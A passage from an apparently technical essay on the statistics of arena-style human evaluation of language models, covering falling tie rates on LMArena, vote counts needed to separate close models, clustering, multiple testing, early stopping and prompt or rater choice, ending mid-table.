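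A change in opponents could produce this pattern. A "both are bad" vote requires two unacceptable answers, and a weak model on Arena today will often face a much stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B collected many of its votes against the weaker models of its own time. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters rejected both answers 20.4 percent of the time in the weakest third of pairs and 14.5 percent of the time in the strongest third. If today's opponents nearly always give an acceptable answer, "both are bad" votes should be uncommon even for weak models.

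Wider gaps in strength between opponents may also reduce plain ties for the weak models, as Rao and Kupper's formula predicts. But this can't be the main explanation for the whole leaderboard, because models near the top and in the middle have equally low tie rates.

LMArena also changed its interface on 27 May 2025, when it officially launched a version that lets people continue a conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models. If the voter picked a winner, both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 30 percent of votes in the 2025 release came after an earlier vote in the same conversation.

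Under this design, the vote decides which answer the conversation builds on, so voters have a practical reason to pick a winner. That might discourage ties, but LMArena hasn't published tie rates before and after the change. The timing of the change also fits only part of the fall in tie rates, since GPT-5.1, released about six months after the new interface, still has a tie rate of 28.0 percent, several points above most leading models of 2026.

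A change in who votes is a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues followed the same voter identifiers over time and found that their share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. New voters were also harsher, from their first recorded vote, than earlier newcomers had been. Both trends would raise the overall share. An influx of new voters could lower it a little, because people who had already cast at least ten votes rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than others in the same month. But even if newcomers replaced all the experienced voters, this difference would explain only a small part of a fall of ten points or more.

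Harder prompts could also reduce ties, since people vote for ties more often on very easy prompts. LMArena reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding, but some of the increase in hard prompts may come from a new classifier. In LMArena's accuracy tests, the new classifier labels about 20 percent more prompts as hard than the old one.

Even a real shift toward harder questions would probably have only a small effect on the tie rate. Suppose a fifth of prompts were very easy and people called ties on them 1.37 times as often as on the rest. If all the easy prompts disappeared, a combined tie rate of 36 percent would fall to about 34 percent. Creative writing has also declined as a share of prompts, which should raise the tie rate slightly if those requests are among the subjective ones on which people usually pick a winner.

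The most likely explanation for the fall in ties seems to be that better opponents led to fewer "both are bad" votes, though the new interface may also have contributed. The 2025 release could provide a first test because it includes votes from before and after the interface changed and records the two kinds of tie separately. If the fall was mostly in "both are bad" votes, ties between good answers could have held steady or even risen. If plain ties also fell, the common expectation that ties increase as models improve would be wrong for Arena over that period.

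## How many judgments it takes to separate two close models

Showing that one model beats another takes about 140 decisive votes if their Arena scores are 97 points apart, about 2,000 if the gap is 25 points, and about 51,000 if it is 5. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. These estimates hold if the two models answer the same prompts side by side and the votes are independent.

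### Deriving the sample size

Suppose model A would win 55 percent of decisive votes against model B in the long run, so the model margin *m* is 0.05. A's share in a sample of *n* decisive votes will vary around 55 percent. When the models are close, the standard error of this share is about 1/(2√*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 100 votes.

Under the usual test, a difference is significant if A's share is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below one half. If the two models are equal, this will happen by chance in 5 percent of studies.

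Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that exists. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would fall short of the line. For 90 percent power, the true margin must be a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it, because 90 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard errors below its center. So

*m* = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√*n*)

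and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4*m*²) ≈ 2.63 / *m*²

Lee gives the same formula. Other standards change only the two numbers in the brackets. For 80 percent power, 0.84 replaces 1.28, so the study needs about a quarter fewer votes.

| Gap in Arena points | Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 63.6% | 110 | 140 |
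| 70 | 59.9% | 200 | 270 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 51,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 | 1.3 million |

For scale, 25 points separated first place from eighth on Arena on 18 November 2026, and 96 points separated first from 118th.

Other calculations give results close to the formula's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favor their own medical answers, estimates that detecting a 65 percent win rate takes about 114 observations, while the formula gives 117. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same win rate as an example and reports power of over 80 percent with 100 raters and about 30 percent with 25. The formula gives 85 and 32 percent.

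Card and colleagues recommend finding the power by simulation. The researcher assumes a win rate, simulates thousands of samples, runs the planned test on each one and counts how often the result is significant. For a plain two-way vote this only confirms the formula, but it also works for designs that have no simple formula.

A study that is too small can mislead even when its result is significant. With 100 votes, the 55 percent model's lead is significant only if the model wins at least 60 of them, which happens about 18 percent of the time. Every study that reaches this threshold will report a lead of at least 10 points over an even split, when the true lead is 5. Card and colleagues warn that if researchers publish mainly significant results, such exaggerations will fill the literature.

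If the number of votes *n* is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest margin that a study will detect 90 percent of the time, which is 1.62/√*n*. For 500 votes this is about 0.07, or 50 Arena points. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, recommend reporting this number, which other fields call the minimum detectable effect, for every evaluation. They had data from 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems from Microsoft, in which people scored translations from 0 to 100. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2, and only 30 of the 183 comparisons were significant. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 1.2 points would have taken about ten times as many.

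### What ties do to the total

The table counts only decisive votes, so a study that allows ties needs more votes in total. The number of extra votes depends on how the gap was measured.

If the gap comes from a ranking that leaves out ties, the table gives the number of decisive votes the study needs. The total number of votes is that number divided by 1 − *t*, where *t* is the tie rate. With a tie rate of 24 percent, about the rate for Arena's leading models in 2026, a study needs about 2,630 votes to get 2,000 decisive ones.

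Arena's main leaderboard counts each tie as half a win. On that scale, separating two models 25 points apart takes the number in the table multiplied by 1 − *t*, or about 1,500 votes in all.

| Gap in points | Total votes, gap measured without ties | Total votes, gap measured with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 680 | 390 |
| 25 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 67,000 | 39,000 |

For any one pair of models, you need the same number of votes whether you count ties as half-wins or drop them. The column that counts ties shows fewer votes because the two columns describe different pairs of models. Half-wins shrink the gap, so two models that are 25 points apart with ties counted are about 33 points apart without them. Half-wins also reduce the noise, since a tie always adds half a win to each side, and this offsets the smaller gap.

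Lee seems to miss the second effect. An appendix on ties counts them as half-votes, which lowers the margin for one of the closer pairs from 0.133 to 0.105 and raises the number of judgments required from 186 to 300. The formula gives that increase if the noise stays the same, but ties are less noisy than decisive votes. The margins imply a tie rate of about 21 percent, so the 300 should fall to about 237. Collecting 186 decisive votes would take about 235 votes in total, so counting ties as half-votes should require almost no extra judgments.

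Without a tie button, raters who see no difference have to guess, so at a tie rate of 24 percent the study would need about a third more votes.

### Comparing models through shared opponents

Models on a leaderboard mostly meet other opponents, and the calculation of scores puts the results together. To find out how precise one model's score is, suppose that it faces opponents of about its own strength whose scores are already known. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points. The standard error of the score is then about 347/√*n*, and the half-width of its 95 percent confidence interval, the number after the ± sign, is 1.96 times as large:

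half-width ≈ 681 / √votes

The next table compares this with the intervals Arena published. The first two rows come from Arena's ranking for a single category of prompts, where models have fewer votes.

| Votes | Formula | Arena's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | ±28 | ±25 |
| 2,927 | ±13 | ±12 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |
| 156,876 | ±2 | ±4 |

The formula fits recent models with up to about 20,000 votes well, partly because its omissions happen to cancel roughly. It ignores that ties reduce noise, which would narrow the intervals by about an eighth. It also ignores that lopsided matches provide less information about a model's strength and that the opponents' own scores are uncertain, both of which widen the intervals. In the version of the leaderboard that excludes ties, only the two widening effects remain, and Arena's intervals are wider than the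 formula predicts. The top model has ±13 on 3,309 votes, where the formula gives ±12, and the second has ±7 on 15,792, where it gives ±5.

The last row is a Llama 3 model from 2024, and its interval is more than twice as wide as the one the formula gives. The formula's intervals are too narrow for models with very many votes. For those models, other sources of error, perhaps including LMArena's reweighting of the votes, must matter more than the number of votes.

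When two models are compared this way, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times that of one score. To detect the gap with 90 percent power, the number of judgments each model needs is about 2.54 million divided by the square of the gap in points.

| Gap in points | Decisive votes, head to head | Votes for each model, through shared opponents |
|---|---|---|
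| 50 | 510 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 12,700 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 51,000 | 100,000 |

Separating two models 5 points apart takes about 200,000 votes in all when each is compared only with shared opponents, four times as many as when the two are compared directly. This is because each vote gives information about only one of the two models, and the errors in both scores add up. The votes also help show how both models compare with the rest of the field, but a developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

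Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. Two models with 1,000 votes each need to be about 50 points apart before the votes can reliably show which is better. On 18 November the top model led by 4 points, and confirming that lead would take nearly 160,000 votes for each of the top two, far more than either had.

Some gaps are too small to detect with any realistic number of votes. On 22 November, the top two models in Arena's ranking for prompts about software and IT services were one point apart. If that were the true gap, separating them would take about 2.5 million votes for each model. The whole category had 3.1 million votes, shared among 427 models.

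### How many comparisons are this close

Lee used the formula to estimate how often a real comparison needs many votes. Among pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect. But 17.6 percent of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median pair in that group needed 506 votes.

The 17.6 percent is six pairs out of 34. If the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 34 percent. Lee's estimates for the closest pairs are just as imprecise. The closest tenth of pairs have margins of 0.082 or less. Separating two models at a margin of 0.082 takes 395 votes, but the confidence interval for that margin corresponds to a range of about 80 to 810 votes.

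The votes also come from Arena's early period, when it often paired strong models with weak ones. The leading models are now much closer together. The seventy or so models within 70 points of the leader form roughly 2,400 pairs, all with a margin of 0.10 or less. Someone comparing two leading models today should expect to need at least hundreds of votes.

Lee found close pairs in other kinds of work too. On BigCodeArena, a site where people can run the code that two models have written before they vote, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. This figure is not very reliable, because Lee included pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes. Two equal models judged 10 times will split the votes 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and so would not look close. A pair with a real difference can also look close by chance.

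### Planning from a pilot study

The formula needs the margin, which is what the study is supposed to find out. Lee suggests estimating it from a small pilot study. The evaluator collects 30 to 100 decisive votes and puts their margin into the formula. If the number of votes required is within budget, the full study can go ahead. If it isn't, the evaluator can switch to a fixed set of prompts on which the models differ more, or report that the study was too small to settle the question. A pilot margin of 0.05 or less means the comparison will probably take a thousand votes or more.

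In Lee's example, one model wins 28 of 50 pilot votes, or 56 percent. The margin is 0.06, and the formula gives about 731 votes.

A pilot of 50 votes is far too small to support a number as exact as 731. The table shows how the answer changes if a few votes go the other way.

| Wins in 50 pilot votes | Pilot margin | Votes that the formula recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 260 |
| 29 | 0.08 | 410 |
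| 28 | 0.06 | 730 |
| 27 | 0.04 | 1,640 |
| 26 | 0.02 | 6,600 |
| 25 | 0 | no finite number |

One more win in the pilot would lower the recommendation from 730 judgments to 410, and one fewer would raise it to 1,640. The 95 percent interval for the pilot's win rate runs from 42 to 70 percent, so the pilot doesn't show which model is ahead.

Errors in a pilot's estimate are most harmful when they make the main study too small. Suppose the true win rate is 55 percent, which takes about 1,050 votes to detect. In about three pilots out of ten, the observed win rate will be 60 percent or more by chance, and the evaluator will plan for 263 votes or fewer. A study of 263 votes detects a 55 percent win rate only 37 percent of the time. When it fails to, the evaluator, who seems to have planned the study correctly, may conclude that the models are equal.

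Lee reports that margins on Arena are stable, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between a pair's margin after its first 50 votes and its final margin. The correlation is high largely because margins range from near-ties to lopsided wins, which 50 votes are enough to tell apart. It doesn't show that 50 votes can tell a margin of 0.02 from one of 0.06. The final results also include the first 50 votes, which raises the correlation a little.

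A pilot is still useful for rough sorting. If one model wins 40 of 50 votes, a small study will do. If it wins between 20 and 30, the evaluator learns only that the comparison may need many votes, and it is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would change a decision. A company that would switch models for a 55 percent win rate but not for 52 might plan for 1,050 votes, whatever the pilot's estimate. Card and colleagues suggest calculating power for a range of possible differences, which at least shows how much the power depends on the assumed difference.

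They also advise against calculating a finished study's power from its own result. A study that narrowly missed significance will always appear to have had power of a little under 50 percent, whatever the true difference was, so the calculation adds nothing to the result.

### Several votes on one prompt, or from one rater

The formula treats votes as independent. When ten people judge the same two answers to the same prompt, their votes are correlated. A model that happened to write a good answer will get most of the ten votes, which are then mainly evidence about that one answer.

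Statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if votes on the same prompt are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With *k* votes on each prompt, a total of *n* votes is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For two near-tied models, ρ follows from how often raters agree. The correlation between two votes on the same pair of answers is four times the average squared item margin, which works out at twice the agreement rate minus one. If raters agree 73 percent of the time, ρ is 0.46.

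| How a study spends 1,000 decisive votes | Independent votes this is worth if raters agree 60% of the time | If they agree 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one vote each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 prompts, two votes each | 833 | 685 |
| 100 prompts, ten votes each | 357 | 195 |
| 10 prompts, 100 votes each | 48 | 21 |

At 73 percent agreement, ten votes on each of 100 prompts give less information than 200 votes on separate prompts. Separating two models 25 points apart would take more than 10,000 votes with ten votes per prompt, compared with 2,000 with one vote per prompt. The more reliable the raters are, the less a second vote on the same prompt adds. To find out which model is better overall, it is usually best to collect the next vote on a new prompt. Repeated votes are useful for other purposes, such as measuring agreement or finding out which prompts a model is good at.

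This assumes that the prompts are a sample of all the prompts people might write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same assumption about automated tests, where questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage. On one reading test, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. The test would need nine times as many passages to bring the standard error down to the uncorrected figure.

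To make this correction, the analyst adds up the signed differences between each prompt's votes and the overall average, then squares each prompt's total. The analyst then sums these squares across prompts, takes the square root, and divides by the number of votes to get the standard error. The standard error grows when votes on the same prompt differ from the average in the same direction, because differences in opposite directions cancel before squaring.

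Producing new answers to the same prompts has similar limits. In an example from Miller, where the difficulty of questions varies evenly from impossible to trivial, having a model answer each question twice reduces the variance of its average score by a third. Six answers reduce it by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

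Votes from the same rater also form a cluster, because each rater has lasting tastes. Suppose five raters cast 200 votes each, and one model's true win rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then ρ is only 0.01, but the 1,000 votes carry only as much information as about 330 independent votes. With 100 raters casting ten votes each, that number would rise to about 920.

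Even a tiny correlation ρ between votes can make a close comparison impossible. If all the votes come from one cluster, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent votes, however many there are. In Lee's example, a pair with a margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 independent votes. If ρ is 0.0001, it needs 1,174 votes. If ρ is 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they are worth at most 1,000 independent votes. A single cluster is the worst case, but a study that draws all its raters from one company or one course may come close to it.

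Lee also checked whether clustering by prompt affects Arena's results and found that it made practically no difference, since only one prompt appeared twice in the pairs studied. Arena therefore avoids the problem, but the result doesn't show that a study that reuses its prompts can ignore it. Arena is also fairly safe from clustering by rater, since its voters cast only a few votes each on average.

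### Testing many pairs at once

A 5 percent risk of a false alarm applies to one test, but comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 tests. If an evaluator runs only 20 independent tests on pairs of equal models, the chance that at least one will look significant is 64 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, each test must be significant at about the 0.1 percent level, so 3.26 replaces 1.96 in the formula. Detecting a 25-point gap then takes about 4,000 direct votes instead of 2,000.

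*AnyRank* (2026), which ranks programs for controlling robots, warns that such corrections can greatly reduce statistical power because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. The votes needed for each pair grow much more slowly than the number of pairs, though. Correcting for all 90,951 pairs on Arena's text leaderboard would raise the number of direct votes needed for each pair a little less than fourfold, to about 7,700 for a gap of 25 points. Having to collect votes for so many pairs adds more to the total than the correction does.

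An evaluator can avoid most of this by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. A company comparing its present model with three candidates has to correct for only three tests, although the four models form six pairs. It can't choose the pairs after seeing the votes, because even among equally good models, the pair with the biggest gap will often look significant.

The same thing happens when someone picks the best of several noisy scores. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 17 points too high on average. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release, which are free of this bias because they weren't used in the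 selection.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the result as votes arrive and stopping once it is significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check gives two equal models another chance to appear significantly different. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent level, the risk is about 14 percent, and with twenty it is about 25 percent. Someone who checks after every vote and keeps collecting votes until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result from two identical models.

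Leaderboards make it easy to keep checking a comparison and stop when the result looks good. A reader does this by visiting daily and announcing a winner on the first day that two models' intervals no longer overlap. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that every new model can prompt a test against each existing one, while the data keep growing.

Arena says that once it starts testing a public model, it can't pause or end the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time.

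The checks don't raise the risk of a false alarm if the evaluator plans them in advance and makes each one stricter. Wei and colleagues use a standard method with three checks. Each requires a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equal) below 0.0221 instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. To keep 90 percent power, the evaluator must plan for about 15 percent more votes. For a 25-point gap, this means three batches of about 780 votes. If the gap is real, the study will end after the first batch about four times in ten. If the models are equal, it will nearly always run to the end and use more votes than a fixed study.

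They also have the evaluator stop and declare no winner if the *p*-value is above 0.5 at any check. This rule can't cause more false alarms, but it misses some real differences. To test the method, they drew repeated samples from Microsoft's stored translation judgments. Planned checks needed about 990 judgments per comparison to reach the same average power as a fixed study with 1,200, a reduction of 18 percent.

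That saving came from a large collection of comparisons, where pairs with an obvious winner finished early and the rule for giving up freed votes that would have gone to nearly equal pairs. An evaluator comparing only two close models can't expect to save as much. On small differences, planned checks alone had less power than a fixed study, and adding the rule for giving up reduced power further for the closest pairs. Wei and colleagues accept this loss because they think some differences are too small to be worth paying to detect. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten automated tests, also finds that early stopping may save almost nothing when the models are close.

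Newer methods let the evaluator check the results at any time. They usually require stronger evidence at each moment, so they have less power than a single test on the same number of votes. According to *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), the most popular one is usually much less powerful than the best fixed test once all the planned data are in. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, one such test left five of nine pairs of neighboring models on a multiple-choice benchmark undecided, one more than an ordinary test did.

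*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) instead revives an older idea. The evaluator plans a study of fixed size and, as the data come in, keeps estimating how likely the final test is to be significant. The study can stop early when a significant result is nearly certain. For leaderboards, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) calculates ranges of ranks that remain valid however often people check the results and whenever they stop.

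For one comparison between two close models, a fixed number of votes is still the simplest choice. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, calculates the number of votes from the formula, adjusts it for ties and repeated prompts, and tests once, after all the votes are in.

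## Choosing prompts and raters to make differences visible

An evaluator who doubles the margin between two models needs a quarter as many votes to detect it. Narrower prompts or more discerning raters can sometimes widen the margin, but the result then applies only to those prompts or raters.

Suppose model A wins 60 percent of decisive votes against model B on code and 50 percent on everything else, and a fifth of users' requests are about code. A's overall win rate is then 52 percent. Detecting that advantage takes about 6,600 votes, while detecting the advantage on code alone takes about 260. A software company would be right to run the smaller study, but the result would be the same if A were much worse than B at everything else.

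An evaluator can also reduce the number of votes needed by asking only which model's answers people prefer on a fixed set of prompts, because the choice of prompts is then no longer a source of error. When raters agree 73 percent of the time, separating two models 25 points apart this way takes about 1,100 votes, spread equally over the prompts, instead of 2,000. The result applies only to those prompts and to the particular answers the models gave.

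### Whether curated prompts widen the margins

Lee argues that curated prompts make models easier to tell apart. Lee compares Arena with MT-Bench, the set of 80 questions on which people compared six models in 2023, and says margins are larger on MT-Bench. However, the paper's own figures show larger margins on Arena.

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Margin that a tenth of pairs fall below | 0.082 | 0.047 |
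| Margin that a quarter of pairs fall below | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 17.6% | 20.0% |

MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row and slightly more near-ties. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the median runs from 0.22 to 0.37 on Arena and from 0.18 to 0.40 on MT-Bench.

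Another of Lee's calculations does favor MT-Bench. With 100 votes per pair, the median result is 6.1 standard errors from an even split on Arena and 9.3 on MT-Bench. These figures correspond to median margins of about 0.26 and 0.34, which don't match the medians in the table. The Arena figure may differ because this calculation seems to include pairs with fewer votes. That can't explain the MT-Bench mismatch, because six models form only 15 pairs. The two sources also compared different models, so even a consistent difference in margins wouldn't show how much the prompts contributed.

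Lee's third comparison avoids that problem by using the same pairs of models on Arena and MT-Bench. For each pair, Lee calculated one model's win rate on each prompt and measured how much it varied between prompts. The median variance was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and Lee concluded that curation makes preferences more consistent.

Almost every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so the win rate on a prompt is either 0 or 100 percent. The variance of these win rates across prompts depends only on the overall win rate. If one model wins about 88 percent of the votes, the variance is 0.102, whether or not the prompts differ. MT-Bench has several votes on many questions. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) counts 3,355 human votes, or nearly three for each question and pair of models. Averaging several votes reduces the variance even if the prompts are no more consistent.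 If 80 percent of raters prefer model A's answer on every prompt, the variance is 0.16 with one vote per prompt and 0.08 with two.

So Lee's data don't show that curated prompts widen margins or make preferences more consistent. Curation may still help when someone picks prompts on which the models are likely to differ, as in the coding example. If they use early votes to choose the prompts, they have to collect new votes afterwards, because some prompts will have looked informative by chance.

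### Hard prompts on Arena

Arena's categories provide a better test, because the same models appear in each. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a ranking that uses only prompts meeting several criteria, such as complexity, problem-solving and the need for specialist knowledge. If hard prompts make differences visible, models should be further apart in that ranking than in the overall one. The next table compares the two rankings for 22 November 2026.

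| Models compared | Points from highest to lowest, all prompts | Points from highest to lowest, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten on all prompts | 26 | 31 |
| Top ten on hard prompts | 31 | 25 |
| Fourteen models in both top fifteens | 33 | 31 |
| First place and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 88 |
| First place and Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 227 |

The top ten models in any ranking are close together in that ranking partly because it was used to choose them. On another set of prompts, some will do worse and the range will widen. This would explain why the first row taken alone suggests that hard prompts spread the leaders out by a fifth, while the second suggests the opposite. The other three rows show almost no change.

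Hard prompts therefore don't seem to separate the leading models much better than Arena's usual mix. The two rankings share many votes, so comparing hard prompts with easy ones might show a somewhat larger effect. Arena's hard-prompt ranking also uses only 48 percent of the votes, which makes its confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Gaps between models would have to be larger by the same factor to be as easy to detect as in the overall ranking.

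Scores in smaller categories can look more spread out merely because they are noisier. In one such category, Arena's top ten models spanned 59 points, more than twice the overall range. But the leading model had only 605 votes and an interval of ±25, and without that model the range was 40 points.

The overall mix of prompts also changes over time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that hard prompts made up about a third of the total in November 2025 and nearly half of the votes a year later. The newer classifier, which labels more prompts as hard, probably accounts for some of the increase. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned some single-model chats into comparisons, and those requests tend to be longer and harder.

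These converted chats also lower tie rates, because Arena discards skipped votes and every vote it keeps from them names a winner. If they supplied a quarter of a model's votes, a tie rate of 32 percent would fall to 24 percent, about the difference between many models of early 2024 and those of 2026. Mercury 2, a recent model with an unusually high tie rate, joined the leaderboard in March 2026, before Arena began counting these votes. Converted chats may explain as much of the recent fall in ties as better opponents do, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because tie rates already seem to have been lower for models released in 2025.

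### Expert prompts

In November 2025 LMArena added a stricter category, Arena Expert. It contains about 5.5 percent of prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on these prompts with general scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. Its most striking example is a pair of models with almost equal general scores.

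| | All prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |
| Gap | Grok ahead by 5 | Claude ahead by 105 |
| Direct votes needed to detect the gap | about 51,000 | about 120 |

Comparing the models on expert prompts takes about 400 times fewer votes, but it doesn't show whether Grok is really 5 points better overall, because the gap on expert prompts is different from the overall gap. The expert ranking is the better guide for someone choosing a chatbot for specialist work, but a poor guide to what most visitors prefer.

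The pair is also an extreme case. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts, more than any other model. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had a median gain of 15 points, while the other models had a median loss of 9. Most near-tied pairs would therefore move apart by much less than 105 points, and some would move closer together.

Because the category is small, a model's interval there is about four times as wide as its overall interval. A model with 20,000 votes would have around 1,100 on expert prompts and an interval of roughly ±20 points. Arena says that expert prompts produce "sharper separations between models", but with the same traffic they would separate more models only if the gaps between models were more than four times as wide as they are overall. An evaluator who writes expert prompts and pays for votes on them doesn't have this problem.

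It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the prompts. On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote, so selecting expert prompts probably selects expert voters too. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards.

### Distributing votes among types of prompt

An evaluator might hope to save votes by keeping a broad set of prompts but spending more of the budget on the types that reveal most. Lee proves a limit on this. Let *wᵢ* be the share of prompts that belong to type *i*, and *mᵢ* the margin between the models on that type. The total signal is

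*S* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ*²

Because the margins are squared, a type adds to *S* whether A or B is better on it. *S* therefore measures whether the models differ on any type, not whether one is better overall.

If the margins are equally large on every type, each vote carries the same amount of information and it makes no difference where the votes go. The theorem covers the harder case in which the evaluator doesn't know where the differences are. If type *i* receives *nᵢ* votes, then in the worst case

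chance of a false alarm + chance of a miss ≥ ½ exp(−*C* × *S* × smallest *nᵢ*/*wᵢ*)

where *C* is a constant. The smallest *nᵢ*/*wᵢ* is as large as possible when each type's share of the votes equals its share of the prompts.

Suppose there are four equally common types and a budget of 1,000 votes. With 250 votes on each type, *nᵢ*/*wᵢ* is 1,000 for every type. With 700 votes on code and 100 on each of the others, the smallest value is 400. If the whole difference between the models lies in one of the types with only 100 votes, the study has no more chance of finding it than a proportional study with 400 votes.

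Lee presents the theorem as a result about signal spread thinly over many types, though the worst case in the proof puts all the signal in the type with the least coverage. Both cases favor proportional allocation, because an evaluator who concentrates votes gains nothing when the signal is spread evenly and may lose a lot when it is all in a type that gets few votes.

When the aim is to find out which model is better overall, the most precise estimate comes from giving each type of prompt votes in proportion to its share of all prompts times the standard deviation of its votes. That standard deviation is 0.5 when voters split evenly and 0.3 when one model wins 90 percent of the time. So if half of the prompts are of each kind, the evaluator should split the votes five to three in favor of the evenly split type. This saves only about 6 percent of the votes compared with an equal split. For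 near-tied models, most types will have standard deviations close to 0.5, so the saving will be even smaller.

Lee does find a use for uneven allocation when most of the signal comes from a few types. The method has two stages:

1. Collect a small, equal number of votes on every type. Lee suggests at least ten times the natural logarithm of the number of types, which is 21 votes each for eight types.
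2. Keep the 10 to 30 percent of types with the largest squared margins, spend the remaining votes on those, and test only the new votes.

In Lee's simulations, this had more power than proportional allocation when the signal was concentrated and less when it was even, because the screening votes were then wasted. Lee also replayed real Arena votes, grouping the prompts by features such as language, and found no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, where each question counted as a type, average power rose from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Both figures are barely above 5 percent, the rate at which two equal models would produce significant results. Since 32 votes should be enough for 90 percent power on MT-Bench's median pair, something in the replay, perhaps a very small budget, must have reduced the power of both methods.

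It is also hard to know when to use the method. Lee recommends it if the top types hold more than 1.5 times their proportional share of the estimated signal, which for the top fifth of types means more than 30 percent. But estimates from a few votes are noisy. If two identical models are compared on many types, chance alone gives the top fifth about 65 percent of the apparent signal, so following the rule would usually mean screening for differences that don't exist. An evaluator with a good reason to expect a difference on code, for example, can skip the screening and plan a separate study of code.

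### Choosing which models to pair

Choosing opponents well also gets more information from each vote. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (2025), which Lee cites, aims to make arena-style comparisons more efficient in this way. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a vote provides about the gap between two models is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the stronger model's chance of winning. This is greatest when the models are equally strong and falls toward zero as the result becomes certain.

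| Gap between the models | Information per vote, compared with an even match |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% |
| 100 points | 92% |
| 200 points | 73% |
| 400 points | 33% |

Avoiding lopsided matches can save only a limited number of votes on a large leaderboard. In Arena's ranking of 18 November 2026, the median model was about 170 points below the leader, so a vote between them gave 80 percent as much information as a vote between equally rated models. Matching the leader only with close rivals would save about a fifth of those votes.

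An evaluator can save many votes by deciding which gaps between models matter. Ten models form 45 pairs, but only nine are neighbors in the ranking. The evaluator can collect a few hundred votes on each model to find the rough order, then directly compare only the neighbors whose order is still in doubt. The final scores should come from a Bradley-Terry model rather than raw win rates, because the models will have faced different opponents.

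### Crowdworkers and experts judging the same answers

Jha tested whether the choice of raters changes the result, using two datasets that kept each rater's verdict. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. In the human votes on MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same pairs, so this second comparison involves no crowdworkers.

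The two raters in each group often disagreed. Any two experts in MultiPref gave different verdicts about half of the time, counting ties. The main analysis therefore uses only the response pairs on which each group was unanimous.

| | MultiPref: crowdworkers and experts | MT-Bench: authors and recruited experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different verdicts, including ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
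| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

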